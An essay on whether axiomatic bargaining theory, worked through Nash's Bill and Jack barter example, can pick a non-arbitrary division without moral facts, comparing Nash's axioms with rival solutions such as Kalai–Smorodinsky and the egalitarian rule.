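# Does axiomatic bargaining avoid arbitrariness if there are no moral facts?

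## The bargaining problem, and what an arbitrary answer would be

Bargaining theory studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements, such as an employer and a union, two governments setting a tariff, or two neighbours with things to swap. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The American mathematician John Nash founded the modern subject in 1950. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* describes two ways to work out what such parties should end up with. One is to model the negotiation move by move and see where it leads. The other, the axiomatic method, is to write down general properties that an answer should have and prove that exactly one answer has them.

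People who think that nothing is objectively valuable have a reason to like the axiomatic method, because it appears to use the parties' own preferences and no premise about what anyone deserves. But after Nash proved his theorem, other theorists changed the list of properties and proved that a different answer was the only one to satisfy the new list, so somebody has to choose the list. Somebody also has to decide how to measure what each party gains, what counts as the situation without a deal, and who takes part in the bargaining. If there are no moral facts to guide these decisions, they may be arbitrary, depending on what "arbitrary" means.

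### The parts of a bargaining problem

A bargaining problem has two parts. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, including through lotteries. The disagreement point, or baseline, is the combination of utilities they get if they don't agree. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can cause disagreement by refusing. A solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem, so it must apply even to cases its inventor never considered. An axiom is a condition that a solution has to meet.

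The model includes nothing else about the negotiation. Two disputes with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point are treated as the same problem and get the same answer, even if one is over toys and the other over a border. This feature is called welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have focused on it. The model leaves out much of what people bring up in real disputes, such as who made the thing or who promised what, except where those matters affect the parties' preferences.

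A good part of the later trouble starts with the utilities. They come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which showed how numbers can represent a person's preferences over lotteries. Nash restated the assumptions in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). A person can rank any two prospects, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, some lottery between the good one and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Replacing part of a lottery with something equally attractive doesn't change how attractive the lottery is. If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function that gives higher numbers to preferred prospects and gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its prizes.

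Suppose that Bill is indifferent between a knife for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a pen and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and the pen has utility 10, the knife must have utility 6. We could have chosen 100 and 120 instead of 0 and 10, which would give the knife a utility of 112 and represent the same preference. In general, if *u* is a correct utility function for a person, so is *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The choice of zero and unit carries no information, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative size of two differences in the same person's utility does.

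Two people's utilities therefore have no common scale. If a book has utility 2 for Bill and 4 for Jack, it does not follow that Jack wants it more. That would be an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Such comparisons cannot be derived from each person's separate preferences over lotteries.

### Bill and Jack

Nash illustrated the theory with a small example in which two people, Bill and Jack, can barter goods but have no money. Both are rational, know each other's tastes, and are equally skilled at bargaining. Neither can affect the other without the other's consent. For simplicity, Nash assumed that the utility of several goods is the sum of their separate utilities.

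| Good | Owner at the start | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Nash added that the utility functions are "of course, to be regarded as arbitrary". If every number in Jack's column were multiplied by ten, the column would still represent the same preferences. Without a deal, Bill keeps goods with a utility of 12 to him, and Jack keeps goods with a utility of 6 to him. Nash set both totals to zero, so that every other number is a gain over having no deal. This fixes the zero point of each scale but not the unit.

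Nine goods, each of which can go to either man, allow 512 divisions. The best of them come from starting with the division in which Bill holds everything, where Bill gains 22 and Jack loses 6, and then moving goods to Jack one at a time, in order of how much utility Jack gains for each unit Bill gives up. The book goes first, since Bill loses 2 and Jack gains 4. The whip, the bat and the hat are next, and for each of them Bill loses 2 and Jack gains 2. The rest follow in this order, with Bill's loss given before Jack's gain: the ball (2 and 1), the knife (6 and 2), the toy and the box (4 and 1 each), and the pen (10 and 1). At each step, Bill has given up as little utility as possible for the level Jack has reached. The ordering requires no interpersonal comparison, because multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten multiplies every ratio by ten and leaves the order unchanged.

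With the book alone, Jack is still 2 worse off than with no deal and would refuse. One more good, such as the hat, makes him as well off as with no deal. Deals that give Jack more than that leave both men better off than with no deal, until Bill's gain falls to zero.

| What Jack holds at the end (Bill holds the rest) | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Book, hat | 18 | 0 |
| Book, hat, whip, bat | 14 | 4 |
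| Book, hat, whip, bat, ball | 12 | 5 |
| Book, hat, whip, bat, ball, knife | 6 | 7 |
| The same with the toy, and the box on the toss of a coin | 0 | 8.5 |

Lotteries fill in the space between these corners. If the two agree to toss a coin for the ball, their expected gains are (13, 4.5), halfway between (14, 4) and (12, 5), with Bill's gain written first. The corners and the straight lines that join them make up the frontier of mutual gains. As Jack's share grows, each extra unit for him reduces Bill's gain by 1 unit on the first stretch, then by 2, then 3, then 4.

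Suppose Bill and Jack had only swapped the book for the pen. Bill would gain 8 and Jack 3, so both would be glad of the trade, but both would prefer (12, 5). An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible outcome is better for one party and worse for none. The swap at (8, 3) fails that condition, as does every other point below the frontier. On the frontier, any move that helps one man hurts the other. The preferences they share therefore rule out the points below the frontier but don't determine which point on it to choose. Nash's rule picks (12, 5), and other rules pick other points.

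### Why someone without moral facts might turn to bargaining

Moral realists think that moral properties exist objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides anti-realists into three groups. Error theorists think that moral judgements are attempts to state truths, but that they fail because nothing makes them true. Their view of "stealing is wrong" resembles an atheist's view of "God loves you". Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are not attempts to state truths. For the philosopher A. J. Ayer, calling stealing money wrong amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, like the price of a diamond and unlike its being made of carbon.

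These positions leave different amounts of moral talk standing. A noncognitivist can go on calling (12, 5) a fair trade, and in doing so expresses approval of it. A non-objectivist can even hold that the trade really is fair, given what people think and feel. The error theorist has neither option, at least when speaking in earnest, because on that view no trade has the property of fairness. But none of the three has to deny that Bill prefers the pen to the ball, or that it would be foolish of Bill to turn down a deal that Bill prefers to no deal. Preferences and means-end rationality survive the loss of moral facts. (A sceptic who doubted reasons of every kind, prudent ones included, would get no help from bargaining theory or from anything else.)

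Contractarianism, the attempt to derive moral rules from what self-interested rational people would agree to, builds on the same materials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, it appeals to people who doubt moral reasons because it replaces the question "why be moral?" with the less troubling "why be rational?". The philosopher David Gauthier made bargaining theory central to such a project in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The economist Ken Binmore came to bargaining theory by a different route. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he follows the error theorist J. L. Mackie in thinking that nobody will understand morality without the facts of anthropology and the theorems of game theory, and he explains fairness as a device that evolved for choosing among the many stable ways people can cooperate.

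Neither project fully meets the error theorist's needs. Gauthier's argument addresses someone who accepts that morality exists but asks why anyone should obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports Anita Superson's objection that the argument fails to answer the amoralist, who denies that there are true moral statements. In *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, Hédoin similarly argues that the naturalism of Binmore's account leaves it vulnerable to moral scepticism. But the error theorist also asks for less than Gauthier or Binmore does, because Bill and Jack need a division that each has reason to accept, even if it doesn't count as just.

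Even so, contractarians face a difficulty that also applies here. If they build moral norms into the starting point of the bargain, the agreement does little to establish the norms that come out of it. If they build in none, the result may simply depend on who would lose less if the talks failed. John Rawls rejected bargaining solutions for that reason in 1958, remarking that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness.

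### What "arbitrary" can mean

Rawls's complaint is one of several that people make when they call a division arbitrary, and they are easy to run together.

A choice is groundless when no reason favours it over its rivals. If Bill and Jack pick a point on the frontier by sticking a pin in it, there is no reason to prefer that point to the one beside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) comes close to calling the choice between bargaining solutions groundless when it concludes that none is clearly best. Each solution meets some conditions that seem plausible for a fair procedure and violates others.

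A choice can also be an artefact of the description, meaning that it depends on something that carries no information about the parties. A rule that gives the whole gain to whoever comes first in the alphabet picks (18, 0), and would pick the opposite end of the line if Bill's name were Zack. The choice of units can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose a rule picks the largest total of the two men's gains. With the table as Nash printed it, the largest total is 18, which the pair reach anywhere between (18, 0) and (14, 4). If we multiply Jack's column by ten, the largest total moves to the far end of the line, where Jack takes everything, even though neither man's preferences have changed.

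Finally, a choice can be imposed, meaning that it reflects the power or taste of whoever made it. That may be an arbitrator who likes Jack, a theorist who is partial to equality, or one of the parties. An outcome that reflects threat advantage is imposed in this sense. It is not an artefact, because it depends on real facts about what each party stands to lose, and it is not groundless, because a weaker party often has an excellent reason to give way. Rawls was troubled that this reason had nothing to do with fairness. An error theorist can notice and dislike the same power, but cannot add that the outcome is unfair.

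Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. Bill and Jack could prevent anyone's taste from deciding the outcome by tossing a coin for the whole gain, with (18, 0) on heads and (0, 8.5) on tails. But before the toss, that lottery is worth only 9 to Bill and 4.25 to Jack, so both would prefer (12, 5).

### Two views and a test

On one view, axiomatic bargaining is a neutral procedure that takes preferences and a disagreement point and returns a division, and its axioms state what it is to be rational when dealing with others. If that is right, an error theorist can use the theory without inconsistency. On the opposing view, the axioms behind each solution express a contestable ideal of fairness. *Game Theory and Ethics* leans towards this second view. It argues that because no solution meets every plausible condition, a theorist who gives up one condition to keep another takes on a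 set of normative judgements, which game theory can help to clarify. *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* likewise warns that axiomatic bargaining reaches a definite answer by relying on a controversial way of weighing the parties' rankings against each other.

The two views can both accept that the axioms contain normative judgements. Even an error theorist about morality can accept a normative judgement such as "Do not turn down something you prefer". The views disagree about whether judgements of that kind are enough. So the test for each choice along the way is whether anyone can give the party who loses by it a reason that uses only that party's preferences and rationality.

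The question arises even in Nash's small example. Nobody loses in moving from (8, 3) to (12, 5). But settling on (12, 5) when (14, 4) was available leaves Bill with 2 units less, and he may ask why he should accept that. His own preferences give him a reason to take 12 over no deal, but they also favor 14 or 6 over no deal, so this comparison gives him no reason to settle on 12 in particular. Jack's extra unit gives Jack a reason to prefer (12, 5), but not Bill unless he cares about Jack. Calling the trade fair brings in the moral premise that the procedure was supposed to avoid. A noncognitivist or a non-objectivist might accept an appeal to fairness if Bill and Jack happen to share attitudes about sharing, but an error theorist needs a reason that relies on no moral premise.

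Another possible reply to Bill is that Jack would walk away from anything less than 5. If that is true, it gives Bill a non-moral reason to accept 12. Whether a bargaining solution can supply such a reason depends on how we interpret the solution.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining solution. On the predictive reading, it describes where the negotiation will end, and is judged by how well it fits real negotiations. On the normative reading, it prescribes a division as an arbitrator would, and is judged by whether it helps the parties reach desirable agreements. Nash used the language of both. He first describes a solution as "the amount of satisfaction each individual should expect to get", and a few pages later says it stands for the agreements that the two might regard as "fair bargains". Binmore treats the Nash solution as a prediction of what two rational people would agree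 on face to face, using whatever bargaining power they have. In his view, rules that maximise the sum of utilities or equalise the gains instead incorporate notions of fairness, because they depend on some standard for comparing one person's utility with another's.

The same axiom can have different justifications depending on whether it is used to predict an outcome or to recommend one. As part of a prediction, the requirement that the outcome be Pareto-optimal rests on the assumption that rational bargainers will not stop while both can still gain. As part of a recommendation, it rests on the view that an arbitrator should not pass up an outcome both parties would prefer. Both justifications support this requirement, but they may not agree on other axioms. Kıbrıs cautions that an axiom need not be desirable in every application.

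The predictive reading is easier to accept for someone who thinks there are no moral facts, because a forecast is true or false whether or not moral facts exist. But it is less useful to someone who has to choose a rule. As long as Jack is free to leave, his willingness to hold out for 5 gives Bill a reason to settle. Once an arbitrator can impose a division on both of them, Jack's resolve no longer determines what Bill can get, and Bill can fairly ask why he should get 12.

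## Choosing the axioms: Nash's four conditions

The case for giving Bill 12 rests on a theorem. Nash proved that only one rule meets four conditions: the rule that picks the outcome at which the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point is largest. Economists now call it the Nash solution. The conditions are:

- Pareto-optimality: the solution never picks an outcome when another feasible outcome is better for both parties.
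- Symmetry: if the parties' positions in the problem are interchangeable, they get equal utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a party's utility numbers does not change the outcome chosen.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the solution still picks it.

Nash numbered only three of these conditions. He built scale invariance into the set-up, because a person's preferences don't determine the unit of their utility, and later writers listed it as a separate axiom. His Pareto condition is slightly weaker than the usual one, since it excludes an outcome only if another is better for both parties. Two positions are interchangeable when swapping the two utilities in every feasible pair leaves the set of pairs unchanged. For example, two people dividing a sum of money have interchangeable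 positions if each one's utility rises in proportion to the money they receive.

### How the proof works

The table below lists the corners of Bill and Jack's frontier. The last two columns show the same gains after we divide Bill's by 12 and Jack's by 5.

| Gains (Bill, Jack) | Product | Rescaled gains | Sum of rescaled gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| (14, 4) | 56 | (1.17, 0.8) | 1.97 |
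| (12, 5) | 60 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (6, 7) | 42 | (0.5, 1.4) | 1.9 |
| (0, 8.5) | 0 | (0, 1.7) | 1.7 |

The largest product is 60, at (12, 5). No lottery between the corners has a larger product. The coin toss for the ball, for example, has a product of 58.5. Two outcomes can never share the largest product, because a coin toss between them would have a larger product than either.

The proof starts with the rescaling, which turns the product-maximising point into (1, 1). Scale invariance guarantees that this changes nothing of substance.

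Next, we show that no feasible pair of rescaled gains adds up to more than 2. Suppose there were a deal worth 1.5 to Bill and 0.7 to Jack, a total of 2.2. Then they could also agree to a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of that deal and (1, 1) otherwise. The lottery would be worth 1.05 to Bill and 0.97 to Jack, a product of about 1.02. But the largest feasible product is 1, so there is no such deal. The same reasoning rules out every other pair that adds up to more than 2, as long as we make that pair's chance in the lottery small enough.

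So the whole feasible set lies on one side of the line where the gains add up to 2. Nash drew a large square around the set, with one side along that line, and made the square symmetric about the line of equal gains. If every point in the square were available, Bill and Jack would be interchangeable, so symmetry would require equal gains. Pareto-optimality would then require the best point with equal gains, which is (1, 1).

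The last step is to remove the imaginary deals. Since (1, 1) is among the real deals, independence requires that it remain the solution, which is (12, 5) in the original units.

Bill and Jack's actual situation is not symmetric in any units, so the symmetry axiom doesn't directly apply to it. The proof applies symmetry to an imaginary problem that is symmetric, then uses the independence axiom to extend the answer to their real one. Someone who rejects the result can therefore dispute either the equal split in the imaginary problem or the step from that problem to the real one.

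The proof also relies on lotteries to fill any dents in the feasible set. Mariotti reports in *Fair Bargains* (1999) that if the set may have dents, no rule that always picks a single outcome satisfies all four axioms. People who refuse to gamble over their shares may face such a set.

### Pareto-optimality and scale invariance

We can see what an axiom contributes by dropping it and looking for other rules that meet the rest. Without Pareto-optimality, the rule "never make a deal" meets the other three. It always gives both parties a gain of zero, even if the units change or options disappear. Bill and Jack would both reject it because they would rather have a deal.

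Pareto-optimality is better as advice to bargainers than as a prediction of what they will do. Mariotti lists four game-theoretic studies in which bargainers who know everything relevant about each other can still reach an agreement that leaves possible gains unrealized.

Without scale invariance, the egalitarian solution qualifies. With the utilities as Nash printed them, it gives each man a gain of 6.75. If we multiply Jack's numbers by ten, it gives Bill a gain of about 16.4 and Jack a gain of about 1.6 in his original units. Scale invariance prevents such artefacts, which an error theorist can welcome. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* object that the axiom is "not really an implication of rationality" and removes the language needed to compare people's gains.

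Neither of these axioms explains why Bill should get 12 when he could have had 14, so we have to look at the other two.

### Independence and the deals nobody chose

Independence is hard to fault when only one person is choosing. Someone who picks the pen from a table with a pen, a knife and a hat should not switch to the knife when the hat is removed. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) generalize this point in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, using a form of independence suited to rules that may pick several outcomes at once. They show that an efficient and continuous rule satisfies this form of independence exactly when it always picks the top available outcomes in a single ranking.

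But Bill and Jack have separate rankings, which put the points on the frontier in opposite orders. Nash therefore offered a separate argument. If two rational people would agree on a certain deal when a large set of options was open, they should also be willing to agree to rule out every option outside some smaller set that contains the deal. They would then face the smaller problem, so its solution should be the same deal.

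The argument is convincing if Bill and Jack have already settled on (12, 5) and then cross out every deal that gives Jack more than 5, because neither loses anything he was going to get. But suppose those deals were never possible. Independence still requires (12, 5), which is now the best Jack could have hoped for, while Bill could have hoped for 18. Bill may feel that only he has compromised. The economist William Thomson made this complaint in general terms, in a passage that Nakada and Nakamura quote. If the options shrink in a way that is skewed against one person, Thomson asked, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

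Nash could reply that the missing deals were never going to happen, so they shouldn't matter. Whether that is true depends on how people bargain. If Jack can use the prospect of a gain of 7 as a reason to hold out for 5, the unchosen deals give him leverage, and he would be foolish to cross them out before he and Bill have settled. In that case, the agreement Nash imagined would not take place. His argument works only if unchosen deals give nobody any leverage, which is very close to what he set out to show. (Models of bargaining as a series of offers are one way to test this.)

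Nash's wording also makes the issue less clear, because he describes the two people as agreeing that the deal is a "fair bargain", though the argument requires only that they would accept it.

Independence has even less support as a requirement on an arbitrator. Mariotti finds it hard to see independence as a compelling requirement of fair arbitration, and agrees with Binmore that Nash's axioms are poor criteria for a fair arbitrator. If we drop independence, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives Bill about 11.2 and Jack about 5.3, satisfies the remaining axioms. Its supporters replace independence with a monotonicity axiom that conflicts with it.

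### Symmetry and the weights

If we drop symmetry and keep the other axioms, a family of rules remains. Each maximises a weighted product, (Bill's gain)^*w* × (Jack's gain)^(1 − *w*), for some number *w* between 0 and 1. Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with first proposing and characterising these weighted Nash solutions, in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that once we choose the answer to one standard problem, the remaining axioms determine the answer to every other.

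| Weight on Bill's gain | Weight on Jack's gain | Outcome | What happens to the disputed goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | (14, 4) | Bill keeps the ball and gets the knife |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | (12, 5) | Jack gets the ball and Bill the knife |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | (9, 6) | Jack gets the ball, and they toss a coin for the knife |

Every point on the frontier is the answer for some choice of weights, so Pareto-optimality, scale invariance and independence together do nothing to narrow down how much Bill should get. But they do ensure that the rule treats different problems consistently once somebody has chosen the weights.

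Economists usually interpret the weights as bargaining power, which is a matter of fact that someone who rejects morality can still appeal to. But we have to measure that power separately from the outcome. If Bill and Jack settle on (14, 4), we can always say afterwards that Bill had twice Jack's power, but this only redescribes the deal. The weights could also come from the number of people each bargainer represents. If Bill spoke for two people with identical tastes and Jack for one, counting each person once would give Bill's gain double weight. Or an arbitrator might give Jack more weight because he is poor. The first proposal assumes that the number of people matters, and the second that poverty does. Bill's and Jack's preferences don't support either assumption.

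For cases where nobody can agree on the weights, Nakada and Nakamura propose a class of rules called coarse Nash solutions, which can pick a set of outcomes instead of a single one. One version rejects a deal only if some other deal beats it under every weighting that hasn't been ruled out. If we know only that Bill's weight is between one third and two thirds, that version keeps the whole frontier from (14, 4) through (12, 5) to (9, 6). This avoids an unsupported choice of weights, but it leaves most of Bill and Jack's disagreement unresolved.

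Nash says that symmetry "expresses equality of bargaining skill". On that reading, the axiom is an assumption about Bill and Jack that might be false. A small difference in skill wouldn't change the answer, since any weight on Bill's gain from about 44 to 55 per cent leads to (12, 5), but a large difference would. Even if the two are equally skilled, someone still has to show that equally skilled bargainers end up with equal gains when their positions are interchangeable.

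### Is symmetry part of rationality?

Harsanyi thought that this followed from rationality, but the economist Thomas Schelling disagreed. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti 2008) traces their dispute to the 1950s, when Harsanyi derived Nash's solution from a bargaining model Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930.

Harsanyi argued that a rational bargainer will not expect an equally rational opponent to make bigger concessions than he would make in the opponent's place. If two people's situations are the same in every respect, neither will offer better terms than the other would offer him, so they will split the gain equally. His example was two firms that share a market and have the same costs, size, capital and even personalities. He thought everyone would expect them to agree on equal profits.

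In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry* (1980, first published in 1959), Schelling replied with an example. Two people can have $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and each person's utility is proportional to the dollars they receive. They readily agree that A gets $80 and B gets $20. Schelling asked what mistake B had made. B expected A to insist on $80, A expected B to give way, B knew that A expected this, and so on. These expectations were all correct and consistent with one another. If B had insisted on $50 while A was certain of getting $80, they would have ended up with nothing. We could call B irrational for accepting an unequal split only if we made equality part of the definition of rationality, and then the argument would assume what it was supposed to prove.

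A defender of symmetry can answer that the example could never happen. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole cents that leave both people with something, so it is hard to see how two people could independently choose 80–20. Schelling's answer was that they need a clue that each can expect the other to notice, such as a note on a blackboard or a report that another pair had split their money 80–20. Equality is also a clue, and in a problem with no other features it may be the only one. But real situations have many features, and Schelling's experiments had shown that people can use them to coordinate. How often people choose equality over other clues is therefore an empirical question.

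Schelling also doubted that equal abilities lead to equal results. If two people bargain over money in a room with a turnstile that lets them out but not back in, and a person's last offer stands after they leave, then whoever gets out first can demand most of the money and force the other to accept it or get nothing. Both people could be equally clever and quick, and a coin toss could give them equal chances of starting nearer to the turnstile, but they would still divide the money unequally.

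Harsanyi's argument does establish the narrower claim that a theory cannot select 80–20 if it must select a single division of the $100 using only the feasible set and the disagreement point. Those inputs contain nothing to distinguish the person who gets 80 from the person who gets 20, so the answer would depend on who is called A and who is called B. But this conclusion depends as much on requiring a single answer as on the two people being alike, since a theory that allowed both 80–20 and 20–80 would also treat A and B alike. Nash openly assumed that there is a single answer. He wrote that it was "our viewpoint" that games of this kind should have values, meaning definite numbers for what each player can expect.

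The same issue matters to contractarians. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that rationality does not imply. On his view, Gauthier's theory and those built on the Nash solution fail because they claim to derive justice from rational agreement but use symmetry to select one of the many possible agreements. If Schelling's example is sound, Thrasher is right that rationality does not imply symmetry. To show that these theories fail, he also needs symmetry to have no other justification free of moral premises.

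Some contractarians have looked for such a justification by leaving the bargaining procedure open. Schelling's unequal outcomes come from some feature of the situation, such as the turnstile or the blackboard. If nobody has fixed the order of offers or the deadline in advance, it is harder to see what would give one of two identical parties an advantage. Symmetry might then follow from what both parties must believe about the available agreements when they agree. This claim about beliefs improves on a bare appeal to equal rationality, but it describes only the beliefs people hold once they have agreed and doesn't explain how they came to hold them. To show that rational parties must reach one particular division, these contractarians would have to prove that the parties' beliefs cannot converge on any other, and they have not done so.

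Mariotti offers a more modest defence, suggesting that symmetry could be a limit on information. If an arbitrator knows only the utilities, and these look the same from both sides, the arbitrator has no basis for treating the parties differently. An error theorist can accept this, because the defence does not claim that the parties deserve equal treatment. It is less convincing to Bill, who may know that he is more stubborn than Jack, or that local custom favours the owner of a pen. If he asks the arbitrator to take that into account, the arbitrator can no longer cite a lack of information and needs another reason for ignoring it.

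### Reaching the same rule without independence

The Nash solution doesn't depend on Nash's particular list of axioms. In 1988 Terje Lensberg replaced independence with a condition called stability, which applies when the size of the group can vary. Suppose Ann, Bill and Jack reach an agreement, and Ann takes her share and leaves. Stability requires that if Bill and Jack then apply the same rule to the deals that keep Ann's utility fixed, they end up with what they already had. The Nash solution satisfies this condition because if the product of all three gains is as large as possible, then the product of Bill's and Jack's gains must be as large as possible with Ann's gain held fixed.

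Many people find stability more plausible than independence. It is also attractive in practice, because under an unstable rule some members of the group have a reason to reopen the deal once the others have left. But they have that reason only if they intend to keep using the same rule. Lensberg also kept symmetry, so his result does not help in choosing the weights.

Mariotti replaced independence with an openly ethical condition based on a test named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. One outcome Suppes–Sen dominates another if it is better for both people, either as it stands or after their gains are swapped. The idea is that it shouldn't matter which person is in which position. Mariotti proved that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never picks a dominated outcome.

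For example, suppose an arbitrator picks (14, 4) for Bill and Jack, and it later turns out that their utilities are on a common scale once we multiply Jack's by 2.9. On that scale, the arbitrator gave Bill 14 and Jack 11.6. The deal at (12, 5) would have given Bill 12 and Jack 14.5. The better-off man would have had 14.5 instead of 14, and the worse-off man 12 instead of 11.6. Someone who didn't care which man was which would have to prefer the second deal.

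Only the outcome with the largest product avoids this objection whatever units we use. Changing the units multiplies all the products by the same number, and swapping the gains doesn't change the product. So an outcome that was better for both men than (12, 5), with or without a swap, would have a larger product, and no outcome has one.

Mariotti's arbitrator believes that people's gains can in principle be compared, even if nobody can find out how they compare. The arbitrator wants to make a choice that nobody could show to be unjust if the missing information came to light. Mariotti concludes that this makes the Nash solution a fair arbitration scheme, at least where the disagreement point is relevant, the utilities measure strength of preference over lotteries, and only utility matters to the decision.

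So the same formula can be derived by starting from rational bargainers or from an impartial judge. The two derivations overlap heavily, so they don't count as independent support for the formula. Both use scale invariance and Pareto-optimality, and both treat the parties as interchangeable, Nash through symmetry and Mariotti through the swap.

Mariotti also proved that, if the parties are always free to accept less utility, Nash's three axioms other than scale invariance imply the ethical condition. Suppose a rule picks an outcome that another feasible outcome would beat if the parties' utilities were swapped. Then the mirror image of the chosen outcome is feasible too, since the parties could reach it from the other outcome by giving up some utility. If the only options were the chosen outcome, its mirror image, no deal, and the lotteries among them, the rule would have to pick the same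 outcome by independence, and that outcome would have to give both parties the same utility by symmetry. But then swapping makes no difference, so the rule has picked an outcome that is worse for both parties than the other feasible one, which violates Pareto-optimality.

An error theorist can accept a rule that also has a moral argument behind it, just as someone who rejects religious law can wash before a meal for medical reasons. But of the two derivations, only Nash's could give Bill a reason of his own to accept 12. It could do so only if he and Jack are evenly matched and evenly matched bargainers end up where the product is largest.

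## Choosing among rival solutions, and the ideal of fairness in each

Jack can complain about (12, 5) as well. He gains 5, while other rules, with theorems of their own, would give him 5.28 or 6.75. Defenders of these rules usually appeal to a kind of equality that sounds fair, but the rules equalise different things, and Bill and Jack's preferences don't determine which kind of equality they should want.

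### Four rivals to the Nash solution

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained. Bill can gain at most 18 in a deal that Jack would accept, and Jack can gain at most 8.5 in a deal that Bill would accept. The largest fraction they can both have is about 62 per cent, which gives Bill 11.17 and Jack 5.28. Howard Raiffa proposed the rule in 1953, and Kalai and Smorodinsky derived it from axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). The rule's ideal of fairness is that a deal should bring everyone equally close to what they could have hoped for.

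The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. Here each party gains 6.75. The solution's ideal of fairness is that people who cooperate should benefit equally.

The equal-loss solution, which Youngsub Chun studied in 1988, is based on the ideal of equal sacrifice. Both parties fall short of their best possible gain by the same amount, and that amount is as small as possible. Bill gets 13.67 and Jack 4.17, so each is 4.33 short.

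The utilitarian solution picks the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, on the view that a gain matters equally whoever gets it. For Bill and Jack the largest sum is 18, which every outcome from (18, 0) to (14, 4) gives. In its plain form the rule ignores the disagreement point, so it would also allow (20, −2), which Jack would refuse. Kıbrıs suggests limiting the rule to outcomes that no party would refuse.

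In the table, *b* is Bill's gain and *j* is Jack's.

| Solution | Formula | Outcome | Who gets the ball and the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest *b* + *j* | (18, 0) to (14, 4) | Bill gets both |
| Equal-loss | 18 − *b* = 8.5 − *j*, as small as possible | (13.67, 4.17) | Jack has a 1 in 6 chance of the ball |
| Nash | Largest *b* × *j* | (12, 5) | Jack gets the ball |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | *b*/18 = *j*/8.5, as large as possible | (11.17, 5.28) | Jack gets the ball and a 14 per cent chance of the knife |
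| Egalitarian | *b* = *j*, as large as possible | (6.75, 6.75) | Jack gets the ball and a 7 in 8 chance of the knife |

Under every rule, Jack gets the book, and Bill gets the pen, the toy and the box. Apart from the whip, the bat and the hat, which the utilitarian can give to either man, the rules differ only on who gets the ball and the knife.

The Nash solution has its own ideal of fairness, though it is harder to see. The product of the two men's gains is largest at the point where no small move helps one man by a larger percentage than it hurts the other. At (12, 5), giving Jack one more unit would take 3 from Bill, which would raise Jack's gain by 20 per cent and cut Bill's by 25 per cent. Giving Bill 2 more units would raise his gain by about 17 per cent and cut Jack's by 20 per cent.

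Two of the rules also require deciding what counts as a party's best outcome. Bill would gain 22 if he took all nine goods, and Jack would gain 10 if he did, but in each case the other man would refuse. Kıbrıs mentions a variant of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, due to Kalai and Robert Rosenthal, that uses these larger figures and gives Bill 11.42 and Jack 5.19. Using the same figures in the equal-loss solution gives Bill 15 and Jack 3, which reduces Jack's gain by more than a quarter.

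### What each theorem assumes

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto-optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom. This axiom requires that one party not end up worse off when the options expand and the other party's best possible gain stays the same.

Their proof resembles Nash's, but it sets aside some real deals, whereas his added imaginary ones. We first divide Bill's gains by 18 and Jack's by 8.5, so that each man's best is 1 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point is (0.62, 0.62). Suppose the only possible deals were that point, each man's best deal, no deal, and the lotteries among them. Bill and Jack would be interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality would require (0.62, 0.62). Then we put the other real deals back. Neither man's best has changed, so by monotonicity neither may end up with less than 0.62, and no other deal gives both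 of them that much.

The abstract of the 1975 paper says that the axioms "describe the behavior of players", but later writers often use the rule as a standard of fairness.

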